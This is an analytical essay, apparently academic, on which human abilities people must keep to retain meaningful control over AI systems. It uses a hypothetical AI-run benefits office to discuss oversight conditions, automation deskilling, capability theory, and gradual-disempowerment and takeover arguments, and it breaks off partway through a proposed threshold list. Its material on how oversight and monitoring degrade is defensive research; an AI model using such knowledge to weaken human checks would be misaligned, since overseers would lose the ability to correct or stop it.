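# Which human capabilities must survive for people to keep meaningful control of AI

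## What control of AI asks of people, and how it can be lost slowly

Meaningful human control of artificial intelligence (AI) is people's ability to understand enough of what an AI system does to judge it by their own aims, and to change or stop it. Oversight is the part of control that involves monitoring a system and intervening when needed. Laws and workplace rules can give people the authority to do these things, but people also need knowledge, time and someone who will act on their objections. They can lose all of these while keeping the formal authority. Psychologists have studied a version of this problem among operators of automated plants for decades, and philosophers and economists have written extensively about the difference between having a right and being able to use it. More recently, AI researchers have begun to ask whether whole societies could lose influence over their own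 institutions without anyone seizing it.

In a hypothetical public benefits office, an AI system decides claims for income support, 40 reviewers check its decisions, and a seven-member board sets the rules. The system decides 4,000 claims a week, so each reviewer checks 100 a week, or 20 a day, with about 22 minutes for each claim.

Suppose that in March a claimant's former employer pays her the wages it has owed her since autumn. The AI system treats the lump sum as regular monthly income and refuses her claim. A reviewer who notices can overturn the refusal, but the system will make the same mistake with the next person in her position. The board can prevent this by reserving all claims with irregular income for human decision, replacing the system, or ending the AI's role in refusals. But board members do not read files, so they learn of the mistake only if reviewers report it or an analyst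 finds it in the statistics, and then seven people have to agree on what to do.

These two levels of control need different abilities. A reviewer has to spot an error in one file. The board has to recognise a pattern of errors, decide how many wrongful refusals it will accept in exchange for faster payment, and have a workable way to run the office without the system. An office could be good at one level and bad at the other. Under a passive board, even forty excellent reviewers would keep correcting the same mistake.

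The setting is close to current practice. Blake reports in *SNAP Benefits Face an AI Shift* that Michigan, Nevada and West Virginia are among the US states that have invested in AI tools that analyse food-assistance cases and flag possible problems.

### What an overseer needs

Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, start from the purpose of oversight, which they take to be reducing risk, and work out when a person in that role could reliably do it. They arrive at four conditions:

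- *Causal power.* The overseer can make a relevant difference to the system or its effects. In the benefits office, her override actually changes the payment.
- *Epistemic access.* She knows enough about her situation, including what the risk is and which action would avert it. She does not need perfect knowledge.
- *Self-control.* She can decide for any course of action open to her and follow through. A severely sleep-deprived reviewer may fail here, and so may one whose job is so dull that no normal person could keep their mind on it.
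- *Fitting intentions.* She wants to reduce the risk, while giving due weight to the other interests at stake.

For Sterz and colleagues, an overseer is effective if and only if she has causal power, epistemic access, self-control and fitting intentions. The first three are also their conditions for moral responsibility, so they can define effectiveness as moral responsibility plus fitting intentions. On this account, a reviewer is not morally responsible for missing an error if her employer denied her the documents that would have revealed it, even if the employer blames her.

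An office can grant an overseer causal power, but Sterz and colleagues warn about "pseudo-options", which only seem to influence the system, such as a broken stop button or actions that the workplace ignores by default. Some overseers lack even a pseudo-option. The Australian Human Rights Commission's *Commissioners welcome Ombudsman probe of automated aged care assessments* explains that a national digital tool, the Integrated Assessment Tool, makes decisions about older Australians' needs and their eligibility for subsidised care at home. According to EconoTimes' *Commonwealth Ombudsman Urges Human Override for Aged-Care Decisions* (2026), human assessors cannot change the tool's results even when they judge an outcome clinically inappropriate, and the Ombudsman found that the responsible department had administered the system unreasonably. The government expects to open a review route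 for exceptional circumstances in January 2027. The Medical Republic's *What are human assessors good for* traces the decision to remove the override to the run-up to the 2024–25 budget, and describes a Senate inquiry at which Senator David Pocock asked officials what the point of the assessors was.

Those assessors could apparently see some of the errors. More training would not help them, because they lack the power to act on what they see. Much of the worry about AI oversight concerns the opposite failure, in which the override works but the person holding it can no longer tell when to use it.

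Sterz and colleagues also list factors that help or hinder each condition. Training can help with all four. Time pressure undermines epistemic access and, in extreme cases, causal power, if the chance to override passes before anyone can act. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's advice (or its silence) when it is wrong, becomes more likely the more reliable the system is, since it is then rational to attend to other things. Accountability may lead a reviewer to read more carefully because she has to justify her decisions, but if she must file a report after every override, she may let a wrong refusal stand to avoid the paperwork.

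Effectiveness in this sense comes in degrees, and Sterz and colleagues leave open how much of it is enough for a given setting.

### Oversight as something an organisation does

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) describes the organisation around the person to whom the four conditions apply. It defines human oversight as deliberate human activity that aims to sufficiently reduce the risks of using an AI system for a specific task. People monitor the system, often with the work spread across several roles or organisations, and intervene when professional judgement, established criteria or the law calls for it. Oversight has to be deliberate because someone must assign people to it and train them.

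They divide the work into at least three layers. In the real-time layer, people halt, change or override single outputs before harm occurs, as the 40 reviewers do. In the systemic layer, people look at the system's behaviour across many cases and retrain it, redesign it or change the work around it. An analyst who notices that refusals of seasonal workers have risen gradually over six weeks is working in this layer. In the compliance layer, people enforce legal and contractual obligations, for instance by checking refusals against benefits law and requiring the supplier to fix the system. The layers depend on each other. For example, a reviewer who keeps seeing the back-pay error can report it to someone able to remove the cause.

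The board does not fit neatly into any single layer. The closest example in the paper is a hospital committee that limits a diagnostic AI to certain groups of patients. But Gaube and colleagues define oversight relative to a specific task for which an organisation uses AI. To have full control, the board must also be able to ask whether the office should use AI for that task at all.

Gaube and colleagues also distinguish three increasingly demanding aims. With handover, people take over when the AI fails or reaches the limit of its competence, as when reviewers decide claims by hand because the system is down. With error detection, people identify bad outputs and decide whether to override them. With synergy, people intervene on wrong outputs and leave right ones alone, well enough that human and AI together do better than either would alone. A reviewer who overturned every refusal would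 catch all the wrongful ones but would also pay many people who do not qualify.

The skills an office must keep depend on what it has promised. Reviewers who only have to detect errors might need only a good sense of what a suspicious file looks like. If the office has also promised to keep paying claimants during an outage, some reviewers must still be able to decide a claim from a blank form, fast enough to handle a queue of thousands.

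Gaube and colleagues judge how effective oversight is by how much the likelihood and severity of harm fall. Harm is the right thing to care about, but a fall in harm is a poor guide to what people can do. Suppose the supplier installs a better model and wrongful refusals fall from 200 a week to 50 (invented figures). The reviewers may get credit for a fall they didn't cause, even as they get worse at finding the remaining 50. To detect that decline, the office would need to measure the reviewers' own ability.

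### Rights, capabilities and conversion factors

Capability theory provides a vocabulary for describing this gap. The economist and philosopher Amartya Sen developed it from 1979 onwards for a different purpose, to judge how well people's lives are going. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Capability Approach* (2011) recounts that he was arguing against theories based only on people's resources and theories based only on their happiness or satisfaction. Two people with the same resources may be able to do very different things with them. The philosopher Martha Nussbaum later used the same idea to build a partial theory of justice, with a list of central capabilities that a society should guarantee to everyone up to a threshold. The United Nations Development Programme has used the approach to assess human development by more than income.

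A capability is a real opportunity to do or be something, as opposed to a formal right to it. A functioning is a capability that someone exercises. A conversion factor is a condition that affects how far a person can turn a resource or a right into a capability. In the standard example, a bicycle gives mobility only to someone who has learned to ride (a personal factor), in a society that allows her to ride (a social factor), where there are decent roads (an environmental factor). The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a similar example for rights, in which a citizen has a legal right to vote but no real opportunity to do so, because the polling station is 200 kilometres away and she has no transport.

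The same terms apply to a single reviewer as to the cyclist. Her right to override the AI is a resource. Being able to override it well, so that she would catch the back-pay error if it came up, is a capability, and catching it on a particular Tuesday is a functioning. Conversion factors affect how far her right gives her that capability. Her training and her experience of real claims are personal factors. Whether her manager treats overrides as diligence or as a nuisance is a social factor. Environmental factors include whether her screen shows the payslips behind the income figure and whether she has enough time in the week to read them.

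Conversion factors can change a great deal while the wording of the right stays the same. If the office triples its caseload to 12,000 claims a week and keeps its 40 reviewers, each reviewer has 60 files a day and seven and a half minutes for each. If opening and comparing the payslips takes ten minutes, reviewers can no longer do that check on every file, even though the procedure manual still gives them full authority to override.

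The distinction between capability and functioning also explains why the office's records can mislead it. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Sen’s Capability Approach* recounts Sen's example that a person who fasts and a person who starves may be in the same nutritional state, although only one of them could have eaten. Similarly, the override log can show zero overrides last week for two reviewers, although only one of them would have caught a wrong decision. She overrode nothing because every decision she reviewed was correct.

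Asking the reviewers would not settle it either. Sen distrusted satisfaction as a measure partly because people adapt to their circumstances. They can be seriously ill and sincerely believe their health is fine. Reviewers who have slowly come to expect less of themselves may likewise say they feel fully in control.

The theory changes in two ways when it is applied to control of AI instead of well-being. Sen and Nussbaum mostly prefer to promote capabilities over functionings, because a free person should be able to leave an opportunity unused. A reviewer does not have the same freedom, because her ability to catch errors exists for the claimant's sake. The office therefore has to care whether she actually checks, as well as whether she can. The second change concerns the board, whose seven members may each judge well alone but still be unable to reach a decision together. Some capability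 theorists call capabilities that people can only hold or exercise with others "collective capabilities", and the power to end the AI's role in the office is one of these.

### Why institutions might stop listening

The reviewer therefore depends on her employer being willing to pay for the time, training and information she needs. Whether institutions will remain willing is the subject of a much larger argument about AI.

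*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes how people could slowly lose influence over the economy, culture and the state as AI replaces human participation in each, in contrast to the more familiar fear of a sudden AI takeover. The paper argues that these systems currently serve human interests fairly well, but that nothing guarantees this. They do so partly because people control them explicitly, by voting, choosing what to buy, striking and boycotting. They also do so because they need people, which is harder to notice because it has always been true. A state needs taxpayers, soldiers and officials, so it has reasons to educate them, keep them reasonably content and hear their complaints. Even a dictator needs human guards, who can refuse an order.

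When AI does the work, they argue, both kinds of influence weaken. Workers lose leverage if their employer can run the business without them. Elections continue, but politicians may rely on AI systems for advice on what to legislate and even on what the law is, and citizens find government harder to follow or criticise. The state also needs its citizens less. Kulveit and colleagues point to "rentier states", which depend more on oil or similar income than on taxes and so are freer to ignore their populations. A state that lives off the taxed profits of AI companies could end up in a similar position. They add that oversight boards might remain but struggle to exercise real control over the AI systems that carry out policy.

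The benefits office is a small example of the less visible half of this. Before the AI system arrived, caseworkers decided the claims. If the board adopted a cruel or stupid rule, they could complain, delay, warn a local newspaper or find an exception for a desperate claimant. Nobody designed this as a safeguard, and it often worked badly because discretion also allows prejudice, but it was a check on the board. An AI system can apply the new rule to every claim the next morning.

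Kulveit and colleagues also argue that where a system already rewards outcomes that are bad for people, AI will pursue those outcomes more effectively. US food assistance illustrates how this could happen without ill will. Blake reports that a new federal law will eventually require most states with payment error rates of at least 6 percent to pay part of the cost of benefits, and that the national rate in fiscal year 2025 was 10.62 percent. So states have a strong financial reason to adopt tools that find errors. A financial adviser quoted in the article points out that states could also save money if stricter verification deterred people who qualify.

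Kulveit and colleagues' full argument goes much further. They think that losses in the economy, culture and the state would reinforce each other, that the result could be effectively irreversible, and that it could end in human extinction. They support this with mechanisms and historical parallels, and one can accept the mechanism for a benefits office while doubting the rest. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) suggests an intermediate step that doesn't require fully autonomous AI. People will probably first compete against teams of humans and AI assistants. If those teams win on efficiency while their output drifts away from what their human members would value, economically and culturally important work drifts too.

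The sharpest criticism comes from sociology. In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) objects that such scenarios contain only feedback that makes things worse. Societies in them slide towards catastrophe without serious opposition, whereas real societies reinterpret new technologies, organise against them, fight over them and sometimes reverse course. This seems right as an objection to the idea that the slide is inevitable. Kulveit and colleagues partly answer it by arguing that companies made rich by AI will use their wealth to shape policy and public opinion, making resistance harder as it becomes more necessary. Still, neither side can say in general whether resistance will succeed.

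The dispute does show how much depends on what people can still do. For the kind of opposition Jedlička expects to arise, some people have to notice that an institution no longer serves them, work out what they want from it, persuade others, and have a practical means of taking the decision back. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) counts disempowerment as permanent only if people have lost meaningful influence and have also permanently lost any realistic means of restoring it. Dependence on AI does not by itself amount to that. An office that relies heavily on its AI system but could go back to human decisions within a month is in a very different position from one that no longer employs anyone who knows how to decide a claim.

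### The irony of automation

That second office is easier to end up with than it sounds, for a reason the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described in *Ironies of Automation* (1983). She wrote about industrial plants and aircraft, where designers automated normal operation and left people to monitor the controls and take over when something went wrong. Taking over requires skill, and automation removes the practice that maintains it. Physical skills deteriorate without use. Knowledge of the process fades too, since people recall best what they use often, and they only build up such knowledge by operating the process and seeing what happens. So an experienced operator who has spent years watching an automated process may have become an inexperienced one. She also has to take over when the process is misbehaving and she needs more skill than usual.

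A company installs an automatic system because it does the job better than the operator, then asks the operator to monitor whether it is doing the job well. She cannot follow its calculations as they happen, so she can only judge whether the results look acceptable. If human judgement was not good enough for the task in the first place, it is unclear how she could judge them. Bainbridge called this an impossible task. Bainbridge also noted that making operators keep a log does not force them to pay attention, because they can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

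The loss may take years to show. Bainbridge reported a concern that automated plants of the time relied on the skills of monitors who had once run them by hand, and that later generations could not be expected to have those skills. Suppose that 30 of the benefits office's 40 reviewers used to decide claims themselves, and that five of those 30 leave each year (these numbers are also invented). In the first year oversight works well, and an evaluation would probably find that it does. After six years all 30 have left, although the office still has 40 reviewers and the same override button.

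Bainbridge's argument about chemical plants applies only partly to offices. Processing a benefits claim does not require the fine timing of a control adjustment. The research Bainbridge cites on attention, which found that people can watch effectively for about half an hour, concerns displays on which very little happens, and a reviewer with 20 files a day is busier than that. The point about knowledge more plausibly applies, because recognising a misread income figure also depends on having worked through many incomes and found out which judgements were right. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) extends the argument to AI agents, systems that carry out many steps on their own, and concludes that "oversight degrades the overseer". The size of the effect still has to be measured, and it may differ between tasks.

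Bainbridge's irony also connects the two kinds of influence that Kulveit and colleagues describe. Much of the competence behind explicit control, such as a vote or an override, comes from doing the work. If so, people can't give up the work and keep that control intact in reserve. When they stop taking part, they lose their usefulness to the institution and also become worse at using the formal powers they have left.

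Deskilling, the loss of an ability through lack of practice, does not always reduce control, however. A reviewer who can no longer add up a column of figures without a spreadsheet has lost little or no control, but if she can no longer tell back pay from a salary, claimants are worse protected than before. The question is therefore which abilities must survive, at what level, in whom, and how we would know.

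The abilities the benefits office may need to keep include judging the evidence in a file, knowing what the office values well enough to say which errors are intolerable, deliberating about that with people who disagree, reaching a decision together, and taking back decisions the office has delegated. Someone has to decide whether it is enough to catch half of the wrongful refusals, or nine in ten. Perhaps all 40 reviewers need to be able to catch them, or perhaps eight would be enough if the difficult files reached them. The office would also have to check whether it still has these abilities without relying on its override log, its harm figures or its staff's confidence, because each can look healthy while the abilities decline.

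## Choosing the capabilities that control depends on

A benefits office might plausibly want to keep five abilities: judging evidence, knowing what one values, deliberating, deciding together and taking back a delegated decision. But it is easy to extend such a list. A software engineer might add programming, and a teacher might add mental arithmetic. The choice matters because the office will measure only what is on its list. The philosopher Ingrid Robeyns (2017) points out in *Wellbeing, Freedom and Social Justice* that the dimensions people select determine what they will observe and what they will miss.

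Capability theorists have argued for more than twenty years about how to choose capabilities, mostly to say what makes a life go well or what a just society owes its members. Control of AI is a different purpose, and Robeyns thinks the right way to choose depends on the purpose and on practical constraints such as time and data. In *Capabilitarianism*, Robeyns (2016) also rejects Nussbaum's view that the capability approach serves only to compare quality of life and to theorise about justice, since others have used it to define economic efficiency, design technology and evaluate small projects. So it could in principle be used for control, but a list made for another purpose may not suit this one.

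### Four ways to choose

In *Capabilities as Fundamental Entitlements*, Nussbaum (2003) lists ten central capabilities that a life worthy of human dignity requires: life; bodily health; bodily integrity; senses, imagination and thought; emotions; practical reason; affiliation; living with other species; play; and control over one's environment. A society cannot make up for neglecting one by providing more of another.

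Two of the ten capabilities directly support control of AI. Practical reason is being able to form a conception of the good and to reflect critically on how to plan one's life. Without it, people have no aims of their own to judge an AI system by. The political half of control over one's environment is being able to participate effectively in the political choices that govern one's life, which include choices about AI. Some of the other capabilities help indirectly. Affiliation, for example, includes being able to imagine another person's situation, which a board member needs in order to understand how a wrongful refusal affects a claimant. Play seems to contribute nothing, since a reviewer can catch the back-pay error without it.

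Nussbaum's list of capabilities is both too broad and too coarse for identifying what control of AI depends on. Two reviewers may both have full practical reason, one of the capabilities on the list, even though only one of them can read a payslip. Nussbaum deliberately keeps the items abstract so that citizens, legislatures and courts can specify them locally. Someone therefore still has to specify them for the control of AI.

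A list of essential capabilities may also reflect the values of whoever writes it. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that Susan Okin found it suspicious that Nussbaum's list had hardly changed after years of cross-cultural discussion, and that Frances Stewart thought it reflected the values of a typical American liberal. People who write about AI oversight run the same risk, because they read and argue for a living and will tend to consider those skills indispensable.

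Sen avoids this by refusing to write a list. In *Capabilities, Lists, and Public Reason*, Sen (2004) warns against building a "mausoleum" for a fixed and final list, and wants people to select and weigh capabilities through public discussion in each context. The benefits office would then bring together claimants, reviewers, taxpayers and board members to discuss which capabilities matter. Sabina Alkire developed a version of this approach in which philosophers propose broad categories of value and local people then discuss what they need. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, when Alkire used it to assess projects in Pakistan, even very poor people valued religion and social participation as well as material well-being. Claimants might similarly tell the office that they most need a person who can explain a refusal, which no reviewer had thought to list.

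Nussbaum objects that Sen's general appeal to freedom is too vague to guide anyone, because freedoms conflict. Rich people's freedom to make large campaign donations reduces the worth of everyone else's vote. In the benefits office, the supplier's freedom to keep its model secret makes it harder for reviewers to find out why the model refused a claim. The office also can't rank freedoms by what people would pay for them. Nussbaum observes that motorcyclists might pay a lot to ride without a helmet, while many citizens would pay little for the right to vote. Claimants would probably pay more for a faster decision than for the board's power to dismiss the AI system, at least until they needed the board to use that power.

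Sen's procedure also assumes part of its own result. Jansson (2015), in *Sen's Perfectionist 'Reason To Value'*, argues that Sen treats deliberation as valuable before any deliberation has shown that it is. Rutger Claassen's *Making Capability Lists* similarly argues that anyone who leaves the selection to democracy already needs a theory of democracy. This is a problem for Sen, who wanted to leave the choice open, but it helps identify capabilities that control depends on. A group that chooses its capabilities by public reasoning must already be able to reason together and reach a decision, so those two abilities belong on the list whatever else the group picks.

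A more serious problem is that people may not miss an ability they have already lost. After ten years of reading only AI summaries of policy, citizens may sincerely see no need to be able to read the policy itself. Sen's warning that people adapt to their circumstances also applies to participants in the discussions Sen proposes. The office should therefore not rely on discussion alone. *Democracy, Philosophy, and the Selection of Capabilities* (2017) concludes that philosophers should look for ways to strengthen democratic selection instead of competing with it. Here, theorists could propose a test, and the people affected could debate it and its results.

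Claassen looks for a middle path between Nussbaum and Sen. *An Agency-based Capability Theory of Justice* (2017) reports complaints that Nussbaum's approach is too "perfectionist", meaning that it promotes a particular view of the good life, and that Sen's is too procedural. Claassen's alternative starts from the fact that people live within social practices. Free people can also move between practices, leave them or reform them, an ability Claassen calls "navigational agency". The basic capabilities are those a person needs to have this agency. A review of Claassen's later book in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews describes three groups of capabilities: empowerment, such as education and civil liberties; subsistence, such as basic health and housing; and political capabilities.

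Deciding claims with a particular AI system is also a practice. A reviewer may be very good at it without knowing how else the office could work. A board with navigational agency could switch to another system, go back to human decisions or change what it lets the AI do. So the ability to leave a practice is central to Claassen's approach, while Nussbaum's list only implies it. Subsistence matters too, because a claimant who will lose her flat in two weeks can make little use of an appeal that takes three months.

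Claassen holds that rational people who merely take part in practices must, on reflection, come to see themselves as able to navigate between them. The reviewer finds this ideal attractive but does not see why people must come to see themselves this way. Control of AI does not depend on Claassen's claim, because meaningful control includes being able to change or stop what an AI system does, which already requires that someone can leave the practice.

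Finally, Elizabeth Anderson starts from equality among citizens. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, she thinks people are entitled to the capabilities they need to escape oppressive relationships and to function as equal citizens of a democracy. Skill at cards does not qualify, because a bad card player can still be a full citizen. Applied to AI, her criterion draws attention to the people affected by the system's decisions. Anderson would object if forty expert reviewers and seven wise board members controlled the system very well but nobody outside the office could question them. Claimants would have to be able to contest a decision and get reasons for it, and the public would have to understand enough to hold the board to account.

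### What AI does to people, and what people need in order to control it

Writers who apply capabilities to AI have mostly asked what AI does to people. Ratti and Graves (2025), in *A Capability Approach to AI Ethics*, judge an AI tool by its effects on Nussbaum's central capabilities, and therefore on dignity. They look for the conversion factors its developers assumed users would have. In one of their examples, a US health-risk algorithm used past spending on care as a measure of need. It rated Black patients as healthier than equally sick White patients, because spending reflects need only among people who can get care.

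One proposal is an internal audit in which developers document how they built the tool and software flags the passages about conversion factors. Ethicists or social scientists then interpret those passages and discuss changes with the developers. In a programme that delivers meals to people with diabetes, auditors might find that the developers had assumed everyone owns a freezer and a microwave. In the benefits office, they might find that the system assumes claimants can photograph their payslips with a phone.

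An office could pass such an audit while losing control of its AI. Suppose a new AI system pays every eligible claimant within a day. Claimants eat better and keep their homes, so the system has expanded their capabilities. That same year, the last reviewers who could decide a claim by themselves retire. Ratti and Graves's questions concern what claimants gain, so an office that asked only those questions would not notice that it could no longer decide claims without the system.

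Ratti and Graves's audit also depends on human abilities. They sensibly recommend software to flag passages because the documents are long, but auditors who could not find an important passage without the software would have no way to tell when it had missed one.

London and Heidari (2023), in *Beneficent Intelligence*, put the relation between resources and functionings into a formula, adapting Sen's notation:

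*b = f(x; s, c)*

Here *x* stands for the resources a person has, including information and any AI system she can use, *c* for her own characteristics, *s* for the conditions of her society, and *f* for a way of using the resources. The result, *b*, is a set of functionings. Her freedom, *Q*, consists of every *b* she could reach by choosing among the resources and ways of using them that are open to her.

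London and Heidari use this formula to say when an AI system really assists someone, and to distinguish assistance from deception, domination and other ways of treating people badly. We can also use it to ask about control. If *b* includes catching the back-pay error, is *b* in the reviewer's *Q*, and would it still be there if someone removed the AI system from *x*? If it would not, the reviewer can catch the error only with the system's help.

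Treating capabilities as preconditions in this way has some precedent. Robeyns cites a study by Tom De Herdt that analysed freedom from public shame as a precondition of agency in a food relief programme in Kinshasa. The same reasoning applies at the benefits office, where shame can keep a claimant from reporting a wrongful refusal.

Xie and Cullen (2025), in *Beyond Procedural Compliance*, come closest to treating control of AI this way. They argue that regulations assume people can already oversee AI and provide no way to develop that ability. They want schools and professional training to teach awareness of one's own thinking, vigilance about sources, systems thinking and shared responsibility. They also note that people bring harmful wishes to AI systems, so overseers must sometimes restrain what others ask for. This seems right, but their list could include almost any intellectual virtue,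 and an office with a limited training budget needs a reason to leave some out.

### Four questions about any ability

None of these authors offers a test designed for control, but their arguments suggest four questions to ask about any ability that someone proposes for the list:

- Does a function of control fail without it? The functions are understanding enough of what the AI does, judging it by one's own aims, and changing or stopping it.
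- Can a tool or an institution replace it?
- Is that substitute independent of the AI that people are trying to control?
- How long would it take to rebuild?

An ability belongs on the list if a function of control fails without it and no independent substitute can fully replace it. How much of that ability people must keep in practice depends partly on how long it takes to rebuild. A hypothetical office that can manage for two weeks without trained reviewers but needs nine months to retrain them has to keep them trained. If retraining took only a weekend, a good manual might be enough.

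The question about independence draws partly on John Alexander's version of capability theory, which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy also describes. A disabled person who can go out only when her friends agree to help has some mobility, but it depends on their willingness. She would be more secure with her own adapted vehicle or a legal right to assistance. Similarly, an office that can check its AI system only with a tool from the same supplier has control only while the supplier cooperates.

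Dependence can cause trouble even when everyone means well. Suppose the system wrongly refuses 200 people a week, half of them because it misreads back pay (these figures are also invented). An independent checking program that catches 90 percent of both kinds of error misses 20 of these refusals. If the supplier instead builds the checker on the same model, and it misreads back pay in the same way, the checker misses all 100 back-pay refusals and 10 of the others, so 110 people a week lose their money.

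The table applies the questions to seven abilities. The answers are judgements, and a different institution might reasonably give different ones.

| Ability | Does control fail without it? | Possible substitute | Is the substitute independent? | Time to rebuild |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Navigating by the stars | Not in a benefits office | Satellite navigation, radar, charts | Usually | Probably months |
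| Writing code by hand | Only if nobody can then check or change the software | AI coding tools, outside programmers | Not if one AI writes both the code and its tests | Years for real expertise |
| Spotting a wrongly refused claim | Yes | Automated checker, appeals | A checker may be; appeals are, but someone must judge them | Long, since it takes experience of real claims |
| Knowing what one values | Yes | Surveys, predictions of preferences | Doubtful if AI also shapes the preferences | Unknown |
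| Giving reasons to opponents | Partly | A vote without discussion | Yes | Unknown |
| Reaching a binding decision | Yes | One official who decides alone | Yes, but people no longer share control | Quick on paper, perhaps slow in practice |
| Revoking a delegation | Yes | A court, or an expiry date | Yes, but both need a working alternative to the AI | As long as it takes to hire and train staff |

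Navigating by the stars, an example from the AI researchers Sharma and colleagues, is easy to leave off the list, but a navy that expects an enemy to jam its satellite signals might include it. This supports Sen's view that the list should vary with the context.

If AI tools write the office's software, the office loses little by employing nobody who could have written it by hand. But someone has to be able to tell whether the software does what the board asked for, because the AI that wrote it is not an independent judge. People need to keep this narrower ability, which often comes with knowing how to write code. Many valued skills probably divide in this way.

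Appeals do not depend on the AI system, but they are an imperfect substitute for reviewers who can spot a wrongful refusal. Many people who could win an appeal may never make one, and when somebody does, a person still has to look at the file and recognise the mistake.

One such capability is knowing what one values. An AI system might predict how a board member would weigh faster payment against wrongful refusals, perhaps better than her colleagues could, but only she can say whether the prediction is right. If she formed her view by talking to the same system, her agreement is weak evidence. It is also hard to say how she would notice that she had lost this ability, let alone recover it.

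The case for giving reasons to opponents is weaker. The seven board members could still stop the AI if they voted without discussion, but they would lose the chance to correct each other first. Perhaps one of them once lived on benefits and knows how often employers pay wages late, and the other six would vote differently if they heard this. Anderson would add that people who must live with a decision are owed reasons for it, but this is an argument from equality, which someone who cares only about control could set aside. Deliberation belongs on the list mainly because a board that never hears objections is more likely to misjudge the evidence.

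The AI's authority could expire every January unless the board renewed it, instead of lasting until the board revoked it. Nobody would then have to start a fight to end it, but people would still need to be able to decide claims themselves, because they would have 4,000 to decide in the first week after it expired.

### Leaving the checking to machines

One might object that people do not need to check what machines can verify. The objection is most convincing in mathematics. Lean is a program that checks each step of a formal proof against fixed rules. Suppose Lean accepts an AI system's million-step proof of the twin prime conjecture, which holds that infinitely many pairs of prime numbers differ by two, as 11 and 13 do.

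Mathematicians lose no control when they rely on Lean to check a proof, even though nobody has to follow every step to know that the proof is correct. Lean is more reliable than a tired referee, and it is independent because it applies the same rules whoever or whatever wrote the proof.

Lean establishes that the proof proves the statement in the file. Whether that statement is the twin prime conjecture is a separate matter. Compare these two sentences:

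- For every number *n*, there is a prime *p* larger than *n* such that *p + 2* is also prime.
- For some number *n*, there is a prime *p* larger than *n* such that *p + 2* is also prime.

The sentence states the conjecture if it says "every", but replacing that word with "some" makes it trivial, because one can let *n* be 1 and pick 3 and 5. Lean would accept a correct proof of either version. The theorem's meaning also depends on how the file defines a prime number. If the definition mistakenly counted every odd number as prime, the theorem would again be trivial. So someone who knows what the conjecture is supposed to say has to read the statement and the definitions, and check that the proof adds no assumptions of its own. This is usually much less work than reading the proof.

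The objection therefore holds for the steps but not for the statement. In the benefits office, people must do a larger part of the work. Suppose the board writes a rule that the system must refuse anyone whose monthly income is above a limit, and a program proves that the system always follows it. The system would still refuse the woman who received her back pay in March, because her income that month was above the limit. The board had not been thinking of people like her when it wrote "monthly income". AI tools could generate awkward cases for the board to consider, but someone on the board would have to look at her case and recognise that the board had not meant to refuse her.

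### Letting a trustworthy AI decide

A more radical objection is that if AI turns out to be wiser than people, they should let it decide. If an AI system wrongly refused fewer claimants than any human panel, gave clear reasons and treated claimants impartially, human overrides would make claimants worse off on average. It would be hard to tell a woman who had lost her income through such an override that keeping humans in charge was worth it.

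An institution could hand over a good deal of governing to AI by delegating one reasonable task after another. This makes it hard to apply the view that people can safely let AI complete tasks, such as driving a car, as long as they do not let it govern. In the benefits office, deciding one claim is a task, but deciding 4,000 a week according to a single reading of "income" is close to making policy, although nobody voted for that reading.

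We can choose these capabilities by asking what people need in order to delegate. A patient who cannot operate on herself delegates the operation, rather than losing control of her body, because she can say what she hopes it will achieve, compare surgeons, get a second opinion and refuse. People who want to delegate decisions to AI have to know what they want from it and judge the evidence that it will do this. If they are delegating as a group, they also have to agree to do so. Afterwards, they have to be able to notice if the AI no longer serves them or if they now want something else, and take the decision back. Even someone who would like AI to decide almost everything has a reason to preserve these abilities.

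This answer has limits, however. Keeping the power to revoke is costly, and people may use it badly. In terms of outcomes alone, it is worth keeping if

*pL > qM + C*

where *p* is the chance that people will rightly revoke the AI's authority, *L* is the harm they avoid by doing so, *q* is the chance that they will revoke it by mistake, *M* is the harm that this causes, and *C* is the cost of staying able to revoke. As an AI system becomes more trustworthy, *p* falls and the case gets weaker. It could remain strong for a long time, because *L* may be enormous if the harm is irreversible. But if AI were trustworthy enough, the inequality would eventually fail. People would need sound judgement to know that this point had come, unless they took the AI's word for it.

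People might also use all of these abilities one last time to give up control permanently, with full understanding. The argument from delegation shows that they need these abilities when they decide, but not that they still need them ten years later. An objection to giving up control permanently therefore needs a different argument, such as that people's aims change or that their grandchildren never agreed. Anderson holds that a contract in which someone irrevocably gives away her fundamental freedoms is void, because other people must respect her as a moral equal whatever she has signed. Someone who cares only about results can reject this, and I know of no neutral way to settle that disagreement.

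There is therefore a case for keeping these capabilities if AI might be wrong, if people might change their minds, or if self-government is valuable in itself. At present, the possibility that AI is wrong is enough reason to keep them.

### The list

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy summarises Robeyns's criteria for a good list of capabilities. The people drawing up the list should state every item explicitly, defend their method, and choose a level of abstraction that suits the purpose. They should draw up an ideal list before trimming it to fit the data and money they have. The list should include everything important, and no item should be reducible to another.

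By those standards, the five abilities do fairly well. Taking back a delegated decision might look like a special case of deciding together, but a board can vote unanimously to end the AI's role and then discover that nobody is left to do the work. Money, time, civil liberties and freedom from shame do not appear as separate items, although control depends on them too, because they work as conversion factors for all five. How much of each capability is enough, and who needs it, are further questions. For control of AI, the capabilities to measure are:

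- *Judging evidence.* Being able to tell whether an AI system's decision or claim is correct, and whether the rule it follows is the one that people meant.
- *Knowing what one values.* Being able to say which outcomes one wants and which errors one would accept, for reasons that one still endorses on reflection.
- *Deliberating with others.* Being able to exchange reasons with people who disagree, before a decision, when any of them might change their mind.
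- *Deciding together.* Being able to reach a decision that also binds those who opposed it.
- *Taking back a delegated decision.* Being able to end or narrow an AI system's authority and get the work done in another way.

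## Setting a minimum level and deciding who must reach it

An office that wants its reviewers to stay able to judge evidence has to decide how able they need to be. Lin, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, propose a minimum for anyone who oversees AI, which they call the Cognitive Integrity Threshold. It is the least understanding of a task that a person in a given role must keep, while working with AI, for her oversight to remain meaningful. They break this understanding into three abilities:

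- *Verification.* She can try to prove an AI output wrong, by finding unsupported steps or contradictions that fluent wording hides. In the benefits office, she notices that the income figure does not fit the payslips.
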